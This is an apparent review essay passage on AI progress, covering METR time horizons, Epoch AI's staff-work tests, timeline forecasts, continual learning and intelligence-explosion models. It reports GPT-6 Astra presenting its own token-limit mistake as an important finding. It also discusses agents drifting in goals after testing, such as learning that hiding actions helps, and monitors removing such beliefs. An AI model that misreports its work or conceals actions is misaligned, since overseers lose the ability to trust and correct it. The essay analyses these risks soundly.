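| 16 hours | 3.4 | 15 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |

Reaching 80% reliability takes longer. If the 80% horizon remains a fifth of the 50% horizon, it takes another 2.3 doublings to pass one month, which adds 10 months at the fast rate or 16 at the slow one.

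The November result is an early check on the projection. An increase from 16 to 40 hours is 1.3 doublings, which would take just under 6 months at the fast rate and about 9 at the slow one. METR published the two figures about 6 months apart. This is weak evidence for the fast rate, because METR changed the tasks in between and the 16-hour figure was a lower bound.

The fast rate might not last. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training a model, so companies could expand it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it uses a large share of their computing power, further increases will be much more expensive.

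### How reliable are the human times?

METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Long tasks are expensive to time. Having three people work on a 167-hour task would take about 500 paid hours, and some of them might fail. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that people in the original study ran out of time after eight hours.

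*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to see how much such errors matter. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are when slower people give up. Taking the failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

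The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A 2.3-fold error would shift the date of a month-long horizon by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the fast rate. The slope could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Those tasks would look too short by comparison, and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon was growing. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

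A second statistical problem directly affects the slope. METR fits its curve as if every doubling of human time made a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length below and above that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

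The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the speed measured since 2023 may come from the tasks rather than the models. But this doesn't explain the growth in 2026, when every leading model was already far above 30 minutes.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

The larger objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and can be scored by a program. METR says its human times are like those of a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project, and expects someone who knew it to be faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

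People often ignore these limits in public discussion. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the workforce.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by comparing 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated METR's side from other benchmark scores.

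A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days per doubling. If agents were improving as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, their horizon on real work would stay about 22 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, projections from METR's tasks will become less useful each year. But four months at one company is a short record, and companies may give their agents harder work as the agents improve.

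Other evidence also suggests that progress has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had shown in 2024 that simple programs could match elaborate agents, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

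### Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models more directly, by giving them its employees' work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it uses for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

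The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

The mistakes were partly failures of self-monitoring. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked to make a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 crowded too much information into one chart. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that someone could act on. They did better on clearly defined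 work. Epoch had already removed one such task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's results are compatible with METR's. A model with a 50% horizon of one week still fails half of the week-long tasks, and Epoch counts a task as done only if nobody needs to correct it. METR's tasks also leave out most of the context and judgment that Epoch's tasks depend on. Epoch's test is small and covers one organisation, but it is better evidence than METR's about whether AI can replace an office worker today. METR's results are more useful for estimating the rate of progress, because Epoch has run only two rounds,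 one month apart.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

To use a time horizon to predict when general AI will arrive, a forecaster has to decide which horizon is long enough. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had to make this choice. They are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Their model uses METR's data to predict when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

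*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of METR's January revision and partly because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which led him to lower the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. Lowering the requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling. It rests on a personal impression, which the group saw as a serious weakness by August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

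The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

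| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Cotton-Barratt | Full automation | 5 to 15 years away (2028 to 2038) |
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
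| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

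The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have so large an effect by November. Such a surprise is a reason to change a forecast, but also to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations start from the same estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so they aren't independent confirmation.

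The group has revised its views in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

In November, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra noted that the post was based only on the public version of METR's report.

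Others think that AI has nearly reached human level by some definitions. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, defined general AI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" there by that standard, with important gaps. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most complete jobs. In an online overview of their research, Herd writes that AIs more competent than people in every way might arrive "fairly soon".

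### How strong is the case for short timelines?

If "short" means within about a decade of 2023, the measured trend supports the prediction even on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose general AI requires a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a year, or 2,000 hours. If the horizon was only 8.5 hours in May 2026 and doubles every seven months, it would reach 2,000 hours after 7.9 doublings, in late 2030. Dividing the horizon by Naam's factor of 33 to allow for untidy work adds five doublings and moves the date to late 2033. With the same allowance and a doubling time of 131 days, the date would be early 2031.

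The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that a year-long horizon is enough. The second assumption is weaker, because an agent could complete year-long programming projects and still choose poor research questions or fail to notice that its experiment is broken. If judgment improves much more slowly than skill at checkable tasks, the horizon could grow for years without producing a system that can do most jobs. Epoch's and METR's results on open-ended work show that this gap exists, but neither group has measured it for long enough to show how fast it is closing.

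The evidence for very short timelines, such as 2027, is weaker. These forecasts assume that the fast rate will continue or increase, and they rely on an estimate of how much AI affects research, though much of the evidence for that estimate is secret. Still, the view that general AI won't arrive in the 2020s is harder to defend than it was in 2023, because agents have gone from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of about a week, at least in programming and related work.

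### How much of the progress comes from scaffolds?

METR's move to new testing software in January gives some idea of how much scaffolds and prompts affect measured time horizons. METR ran five models on the same tasks in the old and new systems, which used somewhat different scaffolds and prompts. The largest change was for GPT-4o, whose horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 in the new one. That is 0.6 of a doubling, and part of it may be chance. In the new system, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 270 minutes on these tasks, 5.5 doublings above GPT-4o.

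So replacing the model mattered far more than replacing the scaffold, which agrees with METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex had no advantage over its plain scaffolds. Most of the increase in time horizons therefore came from improvements in the models, including what they learned by training on whole tasks inside scaffolds.

Having a scaffold still matters a lot, because a model that can't run a command or see the result would fail at nearly all of the longer tasks. Every agent in METR's trend has one, so the comparison shows only that replacing a basic scaffold with a different one has added little on tasks of this kind. Work that lasts for months could depend more on the scaffold, because the agent would have to store and retrieve far more information than its context window can hold.

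## From 2025: memory and learning on the job

METR's tasks test whether an agent can finish one long piece of work, but hardly test whether its work improves over many tasks. Continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, is the faculty from the 2023 list that researchers most often call missing.

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025), Herd compared an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia. They could do simple office work from written instructions but would be hard to employ, because even data entry has common errors and odd cases that people learn to spot. Herd also suspected that METR's tasks happen to need little memory. If so, METR's time horizons may overstate progress on jobs that last for months.

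### Where an agent can keep what it learns

Suppose an agent processes a company's invoices, and someone points out that a supplier called Meyer writes the day before the month, so 03/04 means 3 April. The agent or its developer could store the lesson in any of these places:

| Place | What changes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The correction stays in the transcript, so the next Meyer invoice comes out right | The lesson disappears when the session ends |
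| Note or skill file | The agent writes "Meyer puts the day first" in a file for later sessions | A later session has to find the note and apply it correctly |
| Scaffold | A new step compares every invoice date with the order date | The step costs tokens on every invoice, and a bad one harms them all |
| Tool | A short program converts Meyer's dates | The program gives wrong dates if Meyer changes its format |
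| Model weights | Further training on corrected invoices changes the model itself | The training can damage other skills |

Models learn quickly within a context window. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model, one passage at a time. Its first suggestions were bad, but after Patel showed it a paragraph he had rewritten, its suggestions improved. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his taste. A summary of the session saves only part of this. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

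Notes last beyond a single session. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and it can open skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of tasks, when it needs them. A scaffold can also search a larger store of past events, as Generative Agents did. The hard part is choosing what to write. The model has to work out which information a fresh copy would lack and how that copy will interpret the note. Some models also give their notes too much weight and mention them where they are irrelevant.

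Agents can already improve scaffolds and tools, as Lee and colleagues' search and Voyager's skill library showed. But an agent with thousands of tools may struggle to pick the right one, and one badly written tool can make the agent permanently worse. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, describes how learning has spread from the weights to several stores outside the model.

### How retraining erases old skills

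A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on invoices also changes weights it uses for other things. It can then lose abilities that the new examples don't exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* by teaching a small model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then testing it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

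Their own method reduced the loss to 11%. They replaced one layer of the model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, they trained just the 500 slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. They ranked each slot by

score = (slot's share of all memory use for this fact) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text they had checked, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of the use and appears in 900 of the batches, probably because it helps with grammar. Its score is 0.01 × log(1001/901) = 0.001. A slot with 0.5% of the use that appears in only 9 batches scores 0.005 × log(1001/10) = 0.023, so the method changes that one and leaves the grammar alone. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) found the same pattern when it added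 such layers to existing models. Ordinary retraining learned little and badly damaged the models' performance on maths word problems, while the selective updates caused minimal forgetting.

Lin and colleagues' model had only 1.3 billion weights, and it is unclear how well the figures apply to flagship models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, argues that large models forget much less. Companies already train them in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. Yet Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

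Cost is a separate obstacle. A company's servers handle many users' requests together because all of them use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from January 2026, points out that giving each user different weights would lose much of that efficiency. It predicts that the earliest uses will be updates that many customers share, or private copies for companies that can afford them. Cursor has already made shared updates to Composer, the model in its coding tool, retraining it on data from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

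Other researchers are changing the design of the model. Google's Titans has a small memory network that adjusts its own weights whenever the input is surprising. A successor, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds, so that fast parts can take in new information while slow ones preserve the old. In one test, models had to learn two rare languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model that relied on its context window lost its Manchu when Kalamang was added, while one with three of Hope's memory levels kept nearly all of it. The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Hope was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

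In November 2026 a model improved its own weights without training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on maths problems. It could write code to change individual values and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. It undid its changes in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A model a third of the size reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

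This is a new route to lasting improvement, but a narrow one so far. The model was fixing an existing fault, not learning a new job. Some of its answers ran out of space, in one case after it repeated a sentence 549 times. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents get better at a job as they do it. It covers six domains: software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, databases, sales forecasting and poker. In each, an agent works through a series of problems that share a hidden pattern. The pattern is specific to the test, so the agent can't know it from training.

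In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and the database stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so the agent must discard some of what it has learned.

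A strong model may do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculated

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries when it starts fresh and 9 when it has experience. Its average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the maximum reward is 1, its gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%.

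That is about what the best system achieved across all six domains. The table shows ten of the twelve systems. "Full history" means the agent kept the whole record of its work in the context window.

| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
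| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which summarises long histories | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a list of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad that the model edits | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13 |
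| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything works better than special memory systems, but their results better support the conclusion that elaborate memory systems added little for their cost. Keeping everything beat the notepad with Sonnet and GPT-5.4, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini.

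The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Claude Code gained 65% in sales forecasting and 44% in the database task. The top-ranked system learned almost nothing in poker, software engineering or the disease studies, where false correlations seem to have misled it. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Agents that kept their full history adapted quickly to new conditions, while Sonnet with a notepad was better at applying old lessons in a changed environment.

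A series has at most 90 problems, which is short enough that keeping the full history works well. An employee's first year would produce far more text. No method that changes the weights had yet been tested on the benchmark, and many of its tasks have no known best way to learn, so nobody knows how much of the remaining three-quarters is achievable.

### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

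Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and the main reason for expecting general AI later than many researchers do. Patel compares it to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. However good the instructions become, nobody learns to play. Patel thinks people are valuable at work because they study their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice.

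Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped completely with continual learning still unsolved. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that companies were still training models in one skill after another, which would be a waste if they were close to a system that could learn skills for itself.

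In reply to the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference between how people and AI systems learn is one of degree. People mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could do the same. Current AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve the podcast-editing problems that had frustrated Patel, and that other weaknesses were holding software engineering agents back more.

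Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, makes a more fundamental argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He distinguishes information, such as Meyer's date format, from knowledge, which includes new ways of understanding a subject. He argues that notes can hold information, but no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

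Byrnes's example of a system that really learns is a program that begins an Atari game knowing nothing and improves over a million rounds, each of which changes its weights. If someone trained a language model to imitate this whole process and then fixed the model's weights, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only its temporary calculations. It might imitate a few steps, or a player at a given level, but not the full course of improvement. Similarly, a model can imitate a person who has studied a branch of mathematics for a month, because its training data includes the result of such study, but it can't go through years of study in a field that nobody has written about.

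Byrnes makes two predictions based on thought experiments. The first is that a language model given a textbook on an entirely new science in its context window could not understand, criticise and extend that science. The second is that a group of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for 100 years would come out with new sciences and philosophies, while a group of language models with fixed weights would not. One commenter objected that an agent could fill a database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks, and that refusing to call this learning was arbitrary. Byrnes does not rule out superintelligent language models, and would count a program that kept retraining a model as real continual learning.

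By early 2026 others thought that notes and long contexts would be enough. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, described how Claude Opus 4.6 recalled a data-processing problem from an unrelated project two months earlier and planned around it. Ball saw this as the kind of thing an engineer learns on the job. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical than Patel about many of the obstacles, and in February he predicted that skill files and context would be good enough.

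Frequent model releases strengthen this view. Suppose an agent reserves half of a million-token window for notes and adds 10,000 tokens a day, filling the space in 50 days. If a better model arrives by then and compresses the notes to a fifth of their length, there is room for another 40 days of notes. The agent then has the new model's better general abilities and keeps the job-specific knowledge in its notes.

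*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested the two positions on a model with 8 billion weights, which had to learn three unrelated tasks in turn: using tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly improves the prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. Only a method that changed the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks. However, that method was slow to correct outdated facts, and reinforcement learning did this best. Both notes and retraining helped on tasks in which an agent's actions changed its surroundings.

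GEPA carried one prompt from task to task, and a separate skill file for each task might have prevented that failure. Still, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues also report in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that learning in context is quick and takes few resources but usually can't match the gains from changing the weights.

Ball and Byrnes could both be right, since remembering a fault in a data set is much easier than founding a science. Patel's example of a video editor who absorbs a client's taste over six months lies somewhere in between, and many jobs probably do too. For such jobs, the evidence so far is against the view that today's notes are enough. Forecasts differ accordingly:

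| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | AI learns white-collar jobs as well as people do: median of 2032 |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | The same milestone: median of late 2028 |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | About a decade to fix this and other weaknesses of agents |
| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
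| February 2026 | Mowshowitz | Clear within the year that skill files and context are good enough |

The benchmark results from summer 2026 don't support the last two forecasts, although Asawa and colleagues used models released in April or earlier.

A small survey of AI safety researchers, published in June 2026, found little agreement. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of the seven who answered the question put the chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years below 50%, and three of them put it below 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's jobs would learn continually.

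The survey results include answers from only nine people, and every question was optional. If seven people answer a question, one person changing their mind shifts the result by 14 percentage points. The organisers called the survey fairly low-effort and had shown respondents draft arguments on the subject. It is mainly useful as evidence that people who have thought about the question disagree.

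### One breakthrough or many small steps

Patel expects continual learning to arrive late, but he predicts rapid change once it does. Copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one system would in effect be learning every job at once. If 100,000 copies each work 20 hours a day, they accumulate 2 million hours of experience daily, or about 1,000 working years. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its design, and calls this "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

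Solving continual learning could make takeoff sudden. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that current models may have much more ability than they can use, because nothing transfers what they learn in context into their weights. If someone found a method that did this, developers could apply it to models already in use, and many agents would improve within weeks.

Several things would slow the process. Lessons from different jobs might interfere with one another, and customers may not let a company train on their private data. Greenblatt notes that learning from few examples might take a lot of computing power, which would limit how many copies could learn this way.

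Patel also expects the public to see a poor version of continual learning well before a good one, because companies have a strong incentive to release improvements early. *AI 2027* describes such a transition, with developers retraining their model every week and later every day. Kokotajlo still expects this transition to be short, because AI that can write software as well as the best engineers would speed up the research.

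So far, memory has improved in small steps. Notes, summaries, skill files and frequent retraining each help with some kinds of work, and companies have put all of them into products while they were still flawed. The shift to reinforcement learning in late 2024 is a useful precedent because it also removed a major weakness. METR's time horizons grew faster afterward but did not jump suddenly. The gradual path therefore looks more likely for language model agents. Byrnes expects human-like learning to come from a different kind of AI, to which this record would not apply.

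### Goals that shift after testing

Developers test a model before they release it and assume it will stay much the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if a model keeps learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer.

Herd had explained in April 2025 how this could happen without anyone changing the agent's goals. A goal affects behaviour only through beliefs about the world. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring more about animals. Likewise, an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and store that conclusion. It would then apply the same values to those systems too. It might also learn that hiding an action helps it finish a task.

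An agent learns useful lessons and lessons that change its goals through the same process, so Herd doubted that developers could easily block only the second kind. Herd's examples from existing systems were weak, mostly anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be conscious after long conversations. Herd proposed testing the idea properly by giving agents a memory in simple text-based worlds and watching how their beliefs changed, which would not require very capable agents.

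Eight of the nine researchers in the June survey expected continual-learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected reflection to significantly shift the goals of the first very powerful agents.

Where an agent stores its lessons affects how easily people can find and remove a bad one. If the belief that AI systems are people is in a note, a person or a monitor can find it and delete it, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped in 2023. If it is in the weights, nobody can read it directly, and removing it may mean restoring an older version of the model and losing everything useful it has learned since. Even readable notes make testing harder. If 10,000 companies each build up their own notes for the same model, its developer has in effect released 10,000 different agents after testing only one.

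In a comment on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Herd was somewhat more hopeful about keeping such agents aligned, though still not very optimistic. Herd's main concern there was that nobody knows how much learning it would take to undermine current safety methods, or how good the learning would have to be.

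## AI agents in AI research and the speed of takeoff

Herd expected language model agents to arrive early and then improve gradually. Agents' memory has improved in small steps, but agents now also do part of the research that produces the next model. If they come to do most of it, each improvement could make the next one arrive sooner. This feedback is the main reason to think the improvement might not stay gradual.

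### What slows agents down

The underlying model limits what an agent can do. A better scaffold helps a model use its abilities, but scaffolding achieves little when those abilities are weak, as Auto-GPT showed, and training a stronger model takes months.

Running agents is also expensive. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but chips running agents can't serve customers or train models at the same time. To run ten times as many agents, a company would have to buy more chips or take them from other work.

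The time it takes to run experiments also limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose a researcher needs one day to program an experiment, three days to train a model and one day to study the results. Agents that do the programming and analysis ten times as fast cut the total from 5 days to 3.2, which makes the work about 1.6 times as fast. Even agents that did their part instantly would have to wait three days for the training.

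Finally, weak agents reach users long before strong ones exist. Programmers were using coding agents every day in 2026, while Epoch AI still found no model that met its standard for an employee. This lets people see the agents' faults and gives companies and governments some time to adapt before agents can do most jobs.

These limits can change, though. With better software, a model of a given ability needs less compute to run, and a researcher with good judgment learns more from each experiment. Agents that do AI research can work on both improving the software and getting more out of each experiment.

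### When feedback speeds up progress

A simple model from the economics of innovation separates the cases. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a fixed number of chips, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × Rᵃ / Sᵇ

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice the effort doubles the growth rate, and lower if researchers get in one another's way or repeat the same work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas.

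While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R rises with S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many agents. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S = k × Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

Each doubling of S therefore takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if b is larger. The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months and sets a to 1:

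| | Ideas get harder slowly (b = 0.5) | Ideas get harder quickly (b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Total | 31 months | 87 months |

If the pattern in the left column continued, S would double infinitely many times within 41 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but it could improve enormously before then without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

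The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponents. If a company suddenly had so many AI researchers that the first doubling took 2 months instead of 12, the doublings in the left column would take 5 months in total, and those in the right column 14 or 15. So even if b is larger than a, takeoff could begin with a burst that feels sudden to everyone outside the company.

### Estimates of the feedback

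Researchers can estimate a/b from the history of a field. When effort and software both grow at steady rates, a/b is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. If effort doubled four times while software doubled five times, a/b would be 1.25. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a/b for several types of software. Its central estimates were about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and above 1 for some other types, all with wide margins of error.

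Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for a/b and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten years into the same period.

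That range covers almost every view of takeoff. If a is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, four doublings take 26 months when a/b is 3.6, 41 months when it is 1.2, and more than 34 years when it is 0.4. The central estimate gives only a mild acceleration, so most of the compression Davidson and Houlden expect must come from a fast start.

The historical figures also come from research done by people, so they may not apply to agents, which are easy to copy but may all have the same blind spots. A thousand copies of one model could repeat one another's work more than a thousand people would, which would lower *a*.

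### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

The main objection to the model is that research effort includes running experiments as well as thinking. AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which need chips, and better software doesn't create more chips.

Suppose effort depends equally on the agents' work and on a fixed stock of chips C, so that R = √(S × C). Doubling S then multiplies R by only 1.41. In the left column of the table, every doubling would take 12 months. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, each doubling would take longer than the last, and four doublings would take about 70 months instead of 41.

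Eth and Davidson replied that agents could work around this by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and stopping the unpromising ones early. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply is weaker if researchers have to test their ideas on models about as large as the next one they plan to release, because those experiments would still need a lot of compute.

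The data don't settle whether research labour can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated this using ten years of figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour could replace computing power in their basic model, but not when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

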